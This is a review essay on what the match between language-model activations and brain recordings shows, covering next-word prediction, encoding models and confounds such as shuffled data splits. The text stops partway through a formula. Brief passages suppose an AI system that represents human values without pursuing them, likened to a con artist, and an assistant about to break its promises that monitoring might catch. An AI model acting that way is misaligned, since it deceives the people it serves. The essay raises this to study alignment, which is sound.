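# What the match between language models and the brain implies for humanlike representations in AI

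## What does the claim say, and what would have to be true?

A large language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict the next word in text. When researchers give the model the same story that a person hears in a brain scanner, the model's internal activity predicts part of the person's brain activity. Some researchers explain this match by proposing that the brain also constantly predicts upcoming words. Some people who work on AI safety have hoped that similar learning might give people and machines a similar inner picture of the world. AI systems might then end up with human concepts, which might bring human values with them or at least make those values easier to instil.

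### Next-token prediction

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code* (Nastase, Zada and colleagues, 2026), a review in *Neuron*, gives the example of "running", which may be split into "run" and "ning". The network turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads adjust the list based on the earlier tokens, so "game" gets different numbers in a text about sport than in one about poaching. The last layer produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

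Training then compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next. The penalty at position $t$ is

$$-\log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

where $w_t$ is the actual token. A network that gave the right token a probability of one half pays 0.69. One that gave it a probability of one in a hundred pays 4.6. An algorithm changes the network's weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. Nobody tells the network about grammar or meaning, so whatever it learns of either, it learns because that lowers the penalty. Psycholinguists call the same quantity surprisal and use it to estimate how hard a word is for people to process.

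After learning to predict the next token, chatbots go through more training on examples of good answers and on people's preferences between outputs. A chatbot's good manners may come more from this later training than from next-token prediction, which matters for any argument about values.

### Representations in a network and in a brain

A representation is a pattern of activity that carries information about an input. In a network, it is the list of numbers a layer produces for a token. A single number in the list rarely means anything on its own, and most of the structure is in how the patterns relate to one another. In a well-known, simplified example, taking the pattern for "king", subtracting the pattern for "male" and adding the pattern for "female" gives a pattern close to the one for "queen".

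In a brain, the pattern is the activity of many neurons at once, most of which respond to mixtures of features. Nobody can record all of it. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood flow in small cubes of tissue called voxels, a few millimetres across, and blood flow lags behind the neurons by seconds. Electrodes inside the skull are much faster, but they record only where surgeons place them, and the recordings come mostly from epilepsy patients. Researchers therefore compare models with coarse and noisy measurements of brain activity.

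### How an encoding model works

The two kinds of pattern differ in size and units, so researchers cannot compare them number by number. The usual bridge is an encoding model, a regression that predicts brain activity from features of what the person saw or heard. Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant (2025), in *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework*, set out the recipe for fMRI. With a language model as the source of features, it starts with a person listening to a story in the scanner. The researchers run the transcript through the model and store one layer's activations for each word. They copy those activations at several time delays, to allow for the slow blood flow, and fit a separate regression for each voxel $v$:

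$$\hat{y}_v(t) = \sum_{j}\sum_{d} w_{v,j,d}\; x_j(t-d)$$

Here $x_j(t)$ is the model's $j$-th activation at time $t$, $d$ is a delay, and the $w$ are the weights that the regression estimates. A layer with 1,000 activations and four delays gives every voxel 4,000 weights, which is enough to fit noise. Researchers therefore use ridge regression, which penalises large weights as well as errors.

The score comes from a stretch of data that played no part in the fitting. The researchers predict the voxel's activity there and compute the correlation between the prediction and the recording, or the share of variance that the prediction explains. That score is the model's brain fit. (Neuroscience papers often say "brain alignment", which invites confusion with alignment in the AI-safety sense, an AI system's acting as people want.)

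Even a perfect model could not predict a voxel's response exactly, because the response varies when the same person hears the same passage twice. Researchers use such repeats to estimate how much of the response is consistent, and call this upper limit the noise ceiling. If 25% of a voxel's variance is consistent across repeats, a model that explains 20% of the variance has explained four fifths of what any model could.

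According to Dupré la Tour and colleagues, a good score means only that some of the information in the features is also present in that part of the brain. We can't tell from the score which information this is. It may be meaning, but Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, lists more mundane candidates, including the timing of the words, how common they are, and the tendency of neighbouring moments in a recording to resemble each other.

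### From brain scans to values in five steps

The full argument needs all of the following.

1. The brain predicts upcoming words. Some evidence for this does not depend on language models at all: an electrical response called the N400 varies with how predictable a word is in its context. Whether brain activity before a word already carries a prediction of it is harder to show, and Nastase and colleagues describe that question as still under debate.
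2. A language model's activations predict brain activity for the same words. This could have turned out false even with a brain that predicts all the time, if the brain based its predictions on features that the network lacks.
3. The match exists because both systems predict. Here a rival explanation is available. To predict words well, a network has to pick up grammar, topic and word meaning, and those features might fit the recordings whatever the brain does with them.
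4. The match shows that the two systems share concepts. Prediction could be the true cause of the match while the common content amounts to little more than topic and sentence structure.
5. Shared concepts make human values shared, or easier to instil. A system could have every concept that people have and still pursue something else.

Each step can fail even if the earlier ones hold, so the good evidence for brain fit is not also good evidence for the claims about concepts and values. But the conclusion can still be true if a step fails. A model might share human concepts for reasons that no brain scan would reveal, and then testing its behaviour would be a better way to find out.

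The last step also conflates two claims. If values are "shared", a model acquires human values automatically when it acquires human concepts. The much weaker claim that values are "easier to instil" means only that later training has something to work with, which is more plausible on its face.

### Four grades of likeness

A good deal of the disagreement turns on what "share" means. Take the concept of a promise.

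Suppose people's brain activity differs between hearing a story in which a woman promises to repay a loan and hearing a version in which she only predicts that she will. If a regression can recover that difference from a language model's activations, the language model and the brain have *shared information* about promising, meaning that researchers can read out of one system what the other encodes. An encoding model tests only for shared information. The regression can put nearly all its weight on a few of the language model's dimensions, so it can fit well even if the language model's overall organisation looks nothing like a person's.

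*Shared arrangement* requires that both systems treat the same items as near or far, or group them in the same way. People group a promise with an oath and a contract but separate it from a forecast, even though "I'll be there by six" can be either. The standard test is representational similarity analysis, which measures the distance between every pair of items in each system and checks whether the two sets of distances agree. Brain fit cannot replace this test. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) warns that a model can predict brain activity well and still organise and weight particular dimensions of meaning differently from people. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026) presents evidence that the fit rests on primary, general features of language models rather than idiosyncratic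 ones. That makes an accidental match less likely, but it does not show that people group things as the model does.

Two systems have *shared use* when a distinction they both represent guides inference and behaviour in the same way in both. For example, when people hear that Ana promised to water her neighbour's plants, they conclude that she owes the neighbour something, that the neighbour may complain if the plants die, and that the neighbour can release her from the promise. They draw different conclusions if somebody forced her to promise. Finding the distinction in a network's activations does not establish shared use because, as Nastase and colleagues caution, a structure that researchers can decode from a network may not drive its computations.

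*Shared motivation* is the likeness that matters for values. A system with it would pursue what people care about as well as represent it. For example, it would keep a promise even when it would gain by breaking it. A system could have every kind of likeness described above and still lack this one, as a con artist does. He knows what a promise is, distinguishes promises from forecasts as well as anyone, and reasons expertly about what his victim will expect of him, all of which makes him better at deceiving people.

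### Who holds what

Nastase and colleagues make the fullest case for the early part of the argument. They argue that language models can be cognitively plausible models of the neural computations that support language. On their account, networks and brains both encode all levels of language, from sounds to meanings, in patterns spread over many units, and both learn those patterns from context. They cite studies in which language-model activations predict brain activity much better than handcrafted linguistic features do, and evidence that neither brains nor models represent grammar and word meaning separately.

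The review argues that language models and brains share a format, the distributed population code, which is a narrower claim than that AI is brain-like. It cautions that a linear encoding model alone does not show that the brain uses a similar architecture or algorithm, and that language models differ from brains in circuitry, learning rule, objective and training data. A person would need thousands of years to read what the newer GPT models trained on, while infants act on their surroundings and have aims beyond prediction, such as social affiliation and getting their needs met. The review also notes that language models must be taught to be helpful, while people may be more cooperative by nature. This is quite a concession on the question of values, since it places the source of cooperative behaviour outside next-token prediction. The review is an argued perspective, and several of the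 experiments it relies on are its authors' own.

In *Large Language Models Converge on Brain-Like Word Representations*, Li, Karamolegkou and colleagues (2023) compared word representations from three families of language models with three fMRI datasets. They found that larger models' representations were structurally more similar to the brain responses. After they mapped brain responses into a model's space, the right word was among the ten nearest candidates up to about one time in five, compared with less than one time in a hundred by guessing. They took this to suggest that language models create something like the rich, concept-based mental models central to human understanding. That conclusion concerns how models use their representations, but the experiment measured how the representations are arranged and how well words can be decoded from brain responses. Their later workshop version,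 *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements*, keeps the finding about size but has a more cautious title and abstract.

*Alignment between Brains and AI* makes a broader convergence claim. It compares 630 language and vision models with brain scans and reports that better-performing models resemble the brain more. The people scanned were looking at natural images, so the result is only indirect evidence about reading and listening.

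In online discussion of the 2023 paper, one participant extended the claim to values, asking whether people who expect a future AI to pick its values at random should now expect it to pick from the smaller range that human language and spatial thinking favour. Someone replied that the result shows shared linguistic features, some of them probably relevant to alignment, but does not by itself limit what an AI might value, since a system could represent human values without being motivated to pursue them. The same person thought that overlapping representations would probably help in practice. Another participant objected to the word "brain-like", arguing that a computer that adds numbers by the method children learn at school is not much like a human for that reason, because the method is simply a natural way to solve the problem.

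*Do Deep Neural Networks Have Brain-like Representations?* (2024), a literature review on the AI-safety forum LessWrong, finds only weak evidence that brains and current AI systems naturally converge on common representations. Its main reasons are that the field relies on prediction where it needs explanation, and that measures of similarity disagree so much that the choice of measure can decide the answer. On the first point, it cites Guest and Martin (2023), who argue that a model that works as the brain does will predict the brain, but that successful prediction does not prove that a model works like the brain, because different mechanisms can perform the same function. This is clearly correct as deductive logic, but brain fit can still count as evidence of some strength, and the review treats it that way. It gives more credit to experiments in which researchers use a model to select new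 sentences that raise or suppress activity in the language areas of people whose data were not used to fit the model.

### Why the answer matters for AI safety

People who want an AI system to do something have to specify it in terms that connect to what the system represents. Suppose a developer wants an assistant that never breaks a promise to a customer. If the network has an internal distinction that matches the human one, the developer can target it in training and monitor it for signs that the assistant is about to break its word. If the network instead tracks something that usually accompanies promises in text, such as the phrase "I promise" and its common variants, the training and monitoring will work only until a commitment is worded in an unfamiliar way. AI-safety researchers use the term "ontology identification" for the task of finding human concepts in an AI's model of the world.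 The task would be easier if the AI's concepts overlapped with human ones. One proposed reason to expect overlap is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that the structure of the world leads many different learners to the same concepts.

The LessWrong review raises the possibility that AI systems will have a mix of representations, some close to people's and others with no human counterpart. Such partial overlap would be hard to handle, because a developer who checked only the humanlike representations could find every human concept in place and still miss what the system was doing with the others.

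## What have brain studies found, and does next-word prediction explain it?

The proposal that models match brains because both predict upcoming words rests largely on three papers from 2021 and 2022. The networks they studied, such as OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, are far smaller than current ones. All three papers used encoding models and gave prediction a central place in explaining the match. Later researchers have mostly confirmed the match but argued about the reason for it.

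### Three early studies

*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) compared 43 language models, from simple word vectors to the largest GPT-2, on three sets of brain recordings. In the first, people read short passages a sentence at a time in an fMRI scanner. In the second, patients with electrodes on the brain read sentences a word at a time. In the third, people listened to five-minute stories in a scanner. The researchers looked only at the language network, a group of frontal and temporal regions, mainly on the left, that respond more strongly to sentences than to strings of nonsense words. They took the score of each model's best-fitting layer and divided it by the noise ceiling.

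The largest GPT-2 came close to 100% of the ceiling on both reading datasets and reached 32% on the stories. The ceilings were low, at correlations of 0.32, 0.17 and 0.20. Even the highest corresponds to only about a tenth of the variance in the recordings, so on the reading datasets the model accounted for nearly all of a small consistent signal.

The evidence for prediction came from comparing the models with one another. Schrimpf and colleagues froze each network and trained a simple readout to predict the next word of Wikipedia articles from its last layer. Networks that predicted the next word more accurately also fit the brain data better, with a correlation of 0.44 averaged over the datasets, although the relationship was not significant in the electrode data. Scores on GLUE, a collection of tasks such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether one sentence follows from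 another, did not correlate with brain fit. Networks with higher next-word accuracy also fit the reading times of 180 people better. Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that the brain's language system is optimised to predict language so that it can extract meaning.

A correlation of 0.44 leaves about four fifths of the variation between models unexplained. The models also differed in architecture, size and training data. Schrimpf and colleagues acknowledged that retraining many models from scratch on many tasks would be better, but called this prohibitively expensive.

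In *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing*, Caucheteux and King (2022) trained their own small networks on the same Wikipedia text. Some learned to predict the next word, and others to fill in a missing word from the words on both sides. The brain data came from 102 people who read isolated Dutch sentences, once in an fMRI scanner and once during magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head, millisecond by millisecond. They saved more than thirty networks at 100 stages of training, which gave them 32,400 embeddings, or representations of words.

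Across these embeddings, word-prediction accuracy correlated with brain fit at 0.77 for MEG and 0.57 for fMRI. To separate the effect of accuracy from that of other properties, Caucheteux and King fitted a statistical model that predicted brain fit from the network's depth, width, task, amount of training, layer and accuracy. They then scrambled one property at a time, and the model's predictions worsened most when they scrambled accuracy. This is better evidence than a correlation across off-the-shelf models, since it suggests that accuracy matters beyond the amount of training.

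But two findings from the same study fit the prediction account less well. The middle layers matched the brain better than the output layers did, although the output layer produces the network's prediction. And among the networks trained to predict the next word, brain fit peaked at a prediction accuracy of 32% for fMRI and 43% for MEG, while the most accurate networks reached 46% and fit significantly worse.

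In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) looked for direct evidence of next-word prediction in people. They first asked 50 people to guess each of the 5,113 words in a half-hour podcast from the words before it. On average, people guessed 28% of the words correctly, compared with 6% for always guessing "the". GPT-2's top guess was right for 36% of the words, and the group's most common guess was right for 37%. Mostly the same words were easy to predict for both people and GPT-2.

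Nine epilepsy patients with electrodes on their brains then simply listened to the podcast. Goldstein and colleagues fitted encoding models to predict the patients' brain activity at many moments before and after each word began. A word's static vector, which is the same wherever the word occurs, could predict activity up to 800 milliseconds before the patients heard the word. When GPT-2 guessed the next word wrong, activity before the word matched GPT-2's guess, and activity afterwards matched the word the speaker said.

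Before a word began, brain activity was higher when GPT-2 was more certain of what would come. About 400 milliseconds after the word began, activity was higher when GPT-2 had given that word a lower probability. GPT-2's context-dependent embeddings predicted activity at 208 electrodes in the left hemisphere, including 71 that static vectors, which ignore context, had missed. The fit fell substantially when Goldstein and colleagues swapped the embeddings of a repeated word, such as "monkey", between different places in the story. They concluded that brains and models share three principles: predicting the next word, registering surprise when it arrives, and representing words in context. They added that the internal mechanisms differ.

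### The order of processing

More recent work found that the match also follows an order in time. Raugel, Rapin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, compared 17 language models with the brain activity of people listening to ten hours of an audiobook. The models' first layers best matched early brain responses, and deeper layers matched later ones. This order appeared in transformers and in recurrent networks, which read a text in sequence and carry forward a running summary. This order depended on the model's size and on how much preceding text the model received. Raugel, Rapin and colleagues liken such similarities to bats and birds evolving wings independently.

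The ordering makes a chance match less likely, because a regression with thousands of weights could fit some layer to some moment by accident, but we wouldn't expect accidental fits to put the layers in sequence. The ordering is weaker evidence that prediction explains the match, since any system that starts with the form of a word and works towards the meaning of a passage might show the same order. The study varied size, architecture and context, so it doesn't show whether models with a quite different training objective would have the same ordering.

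### Signals before a word begins

Of these results, Goldstein and colleagues' pre-word signals look most like direct evidence of prediction, but they have a problem that is easiest to see with two words that often go together.

Suppose a listener has just heard "Sherlock" and is about to hear "Holmes". If a vector for "Holmes" predicts the listener's brain activity at that moment, the brain may have prepared for "Holmes". But the brain is also still processing "Sherlock". Because "Sherlock" often comes before "Holmes", a regression can use the vector for "Holmes" to predict the brain's response to "Sherlock", even if the listener expects nothing.

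Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues, in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding* (2026), tested this by replacing the brain data with descriptions of the speech itself, which cannot make predictions. They first found the pre-word effects in MEG recordings of three people who had each listened to ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories. Then they ran the same analysis on the sound of the speech, described by its loudness and its energy in eight frequency bands. An upcoming word's vector predicted the preceding sound, and did so better when the word was predictable. Both effects also appeared when static word vectors replaced the brain data, and in the sound and word vectors of the podcast that Goldstein and colleagues had used.

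As a remedy, Schönmann and colleagues subtracted from each word's vector whatever the previous word's vector could predict, but the effects in the sound persisted. The correction removes the shared information from the vectors, but the recording still contains it, and the regression can recover the connection as long as the vectors still identify the words.

A second dataset, from 27 people who listened to computer-generated speech, makes the objection more convincing. In that dataset, a word's predictability made no difference to how well its vector predicted the preceding sound, and it made no reliable difference in the brain recordings either.

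Goldstein and colleagues' finding about wrong guesses seems open to the same objection. GPT-2 bases its guess on the preceding words, so the guess carries information about those words even when it is wrong. Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023) argued in *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain* that the brain looks further ahead than language models, which mostly learn to predict the next word. Studies like this one, which rely on an encoding model fitting better once it receives upcoming words, also have to account for the overlap between neighbouring words.

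*Reassessing prediction in the brain* (2024), by Azizpour and colleagues, also concludes, from MEG and electrode recordings, that the pre-word signal does not show the brain activating the word in advance. These findings don't rule out prediction in the brain. Schönmann and colleagues say they do not question the role of prediction in language, which a large body of other evidence supports, such as the sensitivity of reading times to small differences in predictability. They suggest that a pre-word signal would be evidence of prediction if it were stronger than the stimulus alone could produce. They found no such signal in their MEG data, though cleaner electrode recordings might contain one.

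Predicting words is also different from learning by predicting them. *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?* (Antonello, 2026), a commentary on this work, describes predictive coding as a theory that the brain learns by comparing its predictions with what happens and adjusting. If the brain does learn this way, it would have an objective like a language model's. A surprise response 400 milliseconds after a word fits that theory, but a brain that learned language in some other way could also find unexpected words harder to process.

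### Rich features instead of a shared objective

To predict the next word of "The keys that the man lost were finally", it helps to know that the subject is plural and refers to objects, and that somebody has probably been looking for them. The same information is just as useful for translating, summarising or understanding the sentence, so a brain could represent it without sharing the network's objective of predicting the next word.

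*Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* (Antonello and Huth, 2024) presents that alternative. Antonello and Huth collected 97 representations from word vectors, language models, translation models and systems that label things like parts of speech, and tested them on fMRI recordings of five people who had each listened to about five hours of podcasts. Like Schrimpf and colleagues, they found that representations better suited to next-word prediction fit the brain recordings better. The correlation they found was 0.847, much higher than that of Schrimpf and colleagues.

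They then measured how general each representation is. For each one, they trained a network to compress ordinary word vectors to 20 numbers, keeping the information most useful for reconstructing that representation. They tested how well those 20 numbers could reconstruct each of the other representations and scored the results as a tournament, in which a representation that shares features with many others wins often. This generality score also correlated strongly with brain fit.

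A score for how well each representation transferred to one taken from an English-to-German translation model also correlated with how well the representation predicted brain activity. That doesn't show that people listening to an English podcast are translating it into German. By the same reasoning, the next-word correlation doesn't show that their brains are predicting the next word.

This argument shows only that the correlation can't settle whether next-word prediction explains the match, not that generality is the true cause. GPT-2's representations scored highest on every measure, so the properties offered as explanations vary together. Generality also depends on which representations are in the pool, and this pool included representations from several language models.

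A defender of the shared objective can also point out that brain fit did not track performance on the other language tasks in GLUE, though it should have if general usefulness is what counts. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as grounds for rejecting alternative objectives. But GLUE may be a poor measure of how rich a representation is. A readout for grammaticality needs only one distinction per sentence, while predicting thousands of different words draws on nearly everything a network has learned. Next-word accuracy could then be the best available measure of rich features even if predicting the next word is not the brain's objective. This account of the two results seems plausible to me, but neither study tests it directly.

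Antonello and Huth's other test compares layers within one language model. Later layers are better for predicting the next word, so if prediction were the source of the match, later layers should explain some brain activity that earlier layers don't. They fitted encoding models using an intermediate layer, a late layer, and both together to measure what each layer contributed on its own. In nearly every voxel, the late layers explained strictly less than the intermediate ones.

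### Why the middle layers fit best

In *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026) asked what the middle layers have that the last layers lack. Their answer relies on intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of values needed to locate any point within a set of points. A crumpled sheet of paper sits in three-dimensional space, but two numbers are enough to locate any point on the sheet, so its intrinsic dimension is two. Similarly, a layer may use thousands of numbers for each token, while the patterns it produces lie near a curved surface of far fewer dimensions.

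Researchers can estimate this from the distances between neighbouring points. Around a typical point, the number of neighbours within a small radius $r$ grows roughly as

$$N(r) \propto r^{d}$$

where $d$ is the intrinsic dimension. Doubling the radius doubles the number of neighbours on a line and quadruples it on a sheet. Cheng and colleagues estimated $d$ for every layer from the patterns that 10,000 short stretches of text produced. They treat a high value as a sign that the layer represents many features of its input. In the language models they tested, information about meaning was also easiest to read out near the layers where the dimension peaked.

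The researchers studied six language models from two families, Meta's OPT and EleutherAI's Pythia, along with three speech models. The brain data were fMRI recordings from three people who each heard about 20 hours of podcast stories, and electrode recordings from nine people who heard a 30-minute podcast. They measured how well each layer could predict the next token by fitting a map from that layer directly to the vocabulary and computing the surprisal, as if the network ended at that layer.

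Surprisal fell steadily from layer to layer and was always lowest at the last. Brain fit peaked 40% to 70% of the way through the language models. The layer with the highest intrinsic dimension was usually the best-fitting layer or its neighbour, and at worst was five layers away in a network of 40. The table gives the rank correlations with brain fit across the layers of each language model. If a layer's ability to predict the next token explained its fit, the values in the surprisal columns should be close to −1.

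| Language model | fMRI fit and surprisal | fMRI fit and dimension | Electrode fit and surprisal | Electrode fit and dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 125M | −0.62 | 0.90 | −0.15 | 0.97 |
| OPT 1.3B | −0.82 | 0.82 | −0.41 | 0.97 |
| OPT 13B | −0.83 | 0.85 | −0.53 | 0.82 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.61 | 0.83 |
| Pythia 410M | −0.39 | 0.91 | −0.60 | 0.88 |
| Pythia 6.9B | −0.27 | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.88 |

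Dimension does better overall, but the two larger OPT models are close to a tie on the fMRI data. Because surprisal and dimension both change with depth, Cheng and colleagues also put them into one regression, across the language and speech models together:

$$\text{fit}_{m,\ell} = \beta_d\, d_{m,\ell} + \beta_s\, s_{m,\ell} + u_m + \varepsilon_{m,\ell}$$

Here $d$ and $s$ are the standardised dimension and surprisal of layer $\ell$ in model $m$, and $u_m$ allows for some models fitting better than others overall. For fMRI, a rise of one standard deviation in dimension went with a rise of 0.63 standard deviations in fit, and surprisal added nothing. In the electrode data, higher dimension and higher surprisal both went with better fit, with coefficients of 0.97 and 0.26. The prediction account implies a negative coefficient for surprisal. Taken at face value, the positive one means that among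 layers of equal dimension, those worse at predicting the next token fitted slightly better.

High dimension alone does not make features predict brain activity well. Cheng and colleagues built random features with no knowledge of language and increased their dimension. The correlation with fMRI activity levelled off at about 0.04, while layers of trained models exceeded 0.1 with a lower dimension. The researchers therefore treat high dimension as a result of learning rich features of language, only some of which help to predict brain activity.

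They also ran an experiment in the other direction, fine-tuning a network to predict fMRI responses better. Its intrinsic dimension rose, and so did the amount of information about meaning that could be decoded from it. This shows that brain fit, dimension and information about meaning can rise together when researchers deliberately improve the fit. But the network was WavLM, a speech model that learns by filling in masked stretches of audio, and the researchers picked the version whose original fit depended most on low-level properties of sound. Such a model has a lot of room to improve in how it represents meaning, so a text model that already represents meaning well might respond differently.

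This evidence counts heavily against the idea that recorded brain activity resembles a network's finished prediction. It counts much less against the idea that learning to predict gave both the brain and the network their features, because a language model's middle layers learn from the same next-token penalty as the last layer. Cheng and colleagues accept that the middle layers' features ultimately serve prediction. A brain that learned by predicting might likewise have many intermediate features and devote little of its activity to the final guess. The last layer of a language model also has to choose among tens of thousands of word pieces, a format that a predicting brain would have no reason to share.

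### What happens during training

Another way to separate prediction from brain fit is to follow a network through training. Cheng and colleagues did this for the largest of their Pythia models and found that dimension and fMRI fit grew almost in step. But next-token prediction also improves during training, so the result is compatible with either explanation.

In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) tested eight Pythia models of different sizes at 34 checkpoints each, over about 300 billion tokens of training. They used five brain datasets and focused on the brain's language network. Brain fit stayed near its untrained level for the first 128 million tokens, rose steeply to a peak at around 8 billion, and then levelled off for the rest of training.

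The researchers compared this curve with two kinds of ability. Formal competence is knowledge of the rules of a language. They tested it with pairs such as "the keys are" and "the keys is", where the model should give the correct version a higher probability. Functional competence is the use of language to deal with the world, including factual knowledge, physical common sense and social reasoning. Brain fit followed formal competence significantly more closely than functional competence, which developed later and kept growing after brain fit had stopped increasing.

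Brain fit rose with next-word accuracy only up to about 2 billion training tokens. After that the correlation weakened, as did the one between brain fit and how well the models' surprisal tracked human reading times. AlKhamissi and colleagues connect this to models becoming better than people at predicting words. Some of this weakening is a statistical effect, since a score that has stopped changing can't correlate strongly with anything. The plateau in brain fit is more informative, because the networks stopped becoming more like the brain even as they got better at the objective the two supposedly share.

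Supporters of the shared objective can reasonably reply that people are mediocre next-word predictors, averaging 28% in Goldstein and colleagues' guessing experiment. The network that best matches the brain should then be one that predicts about as well as people do, and further improvement should not help. Caucheteux and King's result suits this reply quite well, since brain fit peaked before accuracy did. But if a network had moved on to inhuman ways of predicting, its brain fit might be expected to fall, and in AlKhamissi and colleagues' data the fit mostly stayed level. A simpler explanation is that the networks learned early on the features that matter for the brain's language network, then kept them.

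The two recent studies differ somewhat on what those features are. Cheng and colleagues emphasise abstract meaning, while AlKhamissi and colleagues emphasise grammar and sentence composition. The difference may come partly from which brain areas they analysed, since Cheng and colleagues analysed voxels across the cortex. Grammar would be much weaker evidence than meaning for claims about shared concepts.

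### Is next-word prediction necessary?

Some researchers still defend the stronger view. *Brain-AI convergence*, a 2026 article, considers it likely that the brain and AI independently arrived at next-word prediction as a strategy. It argues that prediction suits systems that have to both understand and produce language, and that training data for it is abundant. These are good reasons for a brain to learn by predicting. They don't depend on how well models fit brain data, so the objections to the encoding studies don't weaken them. But these reasons also don't show that prediction explains the match between models and the brain.

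Models trained on other objectives also fit the brain, so the fit isn't specific to next-word prediction. BERT, which learns to fill in missing words using the text on both sides, predicted large portions of the brain data in Schrimpf and colleagues' comparison. Filling in missing words is still a kind of prediction, but Whisper, an OpenAI speech model, was trained to transcribe audio, which is a different task from guessing what someone will say next. Cheng and colleagues found that Whisper's fit to the brain rose and fell with intrinsic dimension, as in the other models they studied.

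The evidence weakens the claim that the brain is a next-word predictor in the same sense as a language model. People do anticipate words, and the brain may well learn partly from its prediction errors, but the match between models and brain activity gives little reason to think that next-word prediction is the brain's main objective. Next-token training still looks like one sufficient way to produce features that brains also have. The number of shared features is less certain, because untrained networks and simple properties of the text account for some of the match.

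## How much of the match between models and brains survives strict controls?

Researchers often report brain fit as a share of the noise ceiling, and that share can be large even when the effect is small. Suppose a model's predictions correlate at 0.30 with the activity of a voxel whose noise ceiling is 0.32. Dividing 0.30 by 0.32 gives 94% of the ceiling. But the share of the voxel's total variance that the model explains is the square of the correlation, which is only 9%. Even a perfect model would explain only about 10%, so a paper could truthfully report "100% of explainable variance" for a model that leaves nine tenths of the voxel's activity unexplained. (Some papers divide the squared values instead, which turns the 94% into 88%.)

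A model that reaches a low ceiling has done as well as the recording allows. But when so little of the signal is consistent, simple properties of the text may be enough to account for most of the consistent part.

The ceiling is also an estimate, and researchers calculate it in different ways. *Low-Rank Tensor Encoding Models Decompose Natural Speech Comprehension Processes* uses five repetitions of one story. In *Brain-Like Language Processing via a Shallow Untrained Multihead Attention Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) instead predicted each person's brain activity from that of the other participants. If each person responds consistently but differently from the others, their method gives a lower ceiling, and a model can then score above 100%.

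### How shuffled data inflates the score

Brain activity changes slowly compared with the pace of a scan, so recordings from neighbouring moments resemble each other whatever the person is reading. This temporal autocorrelation matters when researchers decide which data to hold out for testing.

In an experiment with 96 passages of four sentences each, for example, if researchers shuffle all the sentences before splitting the data, the third sentence of a passage may end up in the test set while the other three stay in the training set. A regression can then predict brain activity during the third sentence by copying activity from its neighbours, if the features show which sentences belong together. With a contiguous split, the researchers hold out whole passages, so this copying no longer works.

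Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, tested how far copying alone could go. They reanalysed the three datasets that Schrimpf and colleagues had used, with features that contain no linguistic information. Sentence $i$ gets one number for every sentence $j$ in the experiment. Leaving out a scaling factor, that number is

$$x_{ij} = \begin{cases} e^{-(i-j)^2/2\sigma^2} & \text{if } i \text{ and } j \text{ are in the same passage} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

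Sentences in the same passage get overlapping lists of numbers, with more overlap the closer together the sentences are, while the lists for sentences in different passages don't overlap. The researchers chose the width $\sigma$ that worked best for each dataset, which gives these features a slight advantage.

With shuffled splits, the trivial features predicted brain activity better than the largest GPT-2 in both passage-reading experiments. They accounted for 82% of what GPT-2 explained in one and 63% in the other. For the stories heard in the scanner, they explained over 100 times as much variance as GPT-2. In the electrode recordings, they did about 92% as well as GPT-2.

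A language model can benefit from shuffling in the same way. It processes each sentence along with the earlier ones in the passage, so its activations for neighbouring sentences are similar. Some of this similarity is legitimate, because sentences in a passage share a topic, and the brain may well respond to the topic. But with a shuffled split, the model also gets credit for predicting anything else that lasted through the passage, such as the participant's drowsiness.

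Shuffling even reversed the ranking of GPT-2's layers. The middle layers fit best with contiguous splits, but the early and late layers did with shuffled ones. Across layers, the two sets of scores correlated at −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in the other. The contiguous result agrees with the studies by Caucheteux and King and by Cheng and colleagues, which found the best fit in the middle layers.

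### Why untrained networks score well

Schrimpf and colleagues found that networks with random weights, which have learned nothing about language, still predicted brain activity fairly well. Some researchers speculated that the transformer architecture is brain-like even before training.

Feghhi and colleagues traced the score of an untrained GPT-2 on the passages to the length of each sentence and its position in the passage. Both affect the model's activations even when its weights are random. GPT-2 contains a function that turns inputs averaging zero into outputs averaging slightly above zero. The researchers summed the activations for each sentence's tokens, so longer sentences get larger totals. GPT-2 also adds a particular vector at each position in the text. Even when these vectors are random, two sentences that both come third in their passages receive similar ones.

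With whole passages held out, length and position predicted brain activity better than any combination that included the untrained network. They accounted for 98% of the untrained network's score in one experiment and all of it in the other. After correction for the number of tests, adding the network did not significantly improve the prediction in any voxel.

AlKhamissi and colleagues disagree. They repeated these controls on the passage data and report that length and position explained little of the variance compared with the networks they tested. They then built a small untrained network out of attention heads. This network averaged a correlation of 0.32 over five brain datasets, while the trained GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 models in the same comparison averaged between 0.18 and 0.25. They had set aside two of the five datasets while designing the network. It beat every trained model on one of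 these, but on the other, which used a varied set of single sentences, it scored 0.19 while the trained models scored at least 0.29.

They conclude that the human language system may work like a generic, untrained encoder that passes features to a trained decoder. The results could also mean that a network can score well on these datasets without encoding much about language. In their tests, averaging the tokens' random vectors worked nearly as well as attention. A random vector still identifies its token, so the average is a rough record of which words the person has read.

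Whichever of these readings is right, the part of the fit that is present before training can't be evidence that next-token training produces humanlike concepts.

### What a trained model adds

For the trained GPT-2, Feghhi and colleagues added features in order of complexity and measured how much of GPT-2's score each set could account for:

$$\Omega = 1 - \frac{R^2_{\text{simple + GPT-2}} - R^2_{\text{simple}}}{R^2_{\text{GPT-2}}}$$

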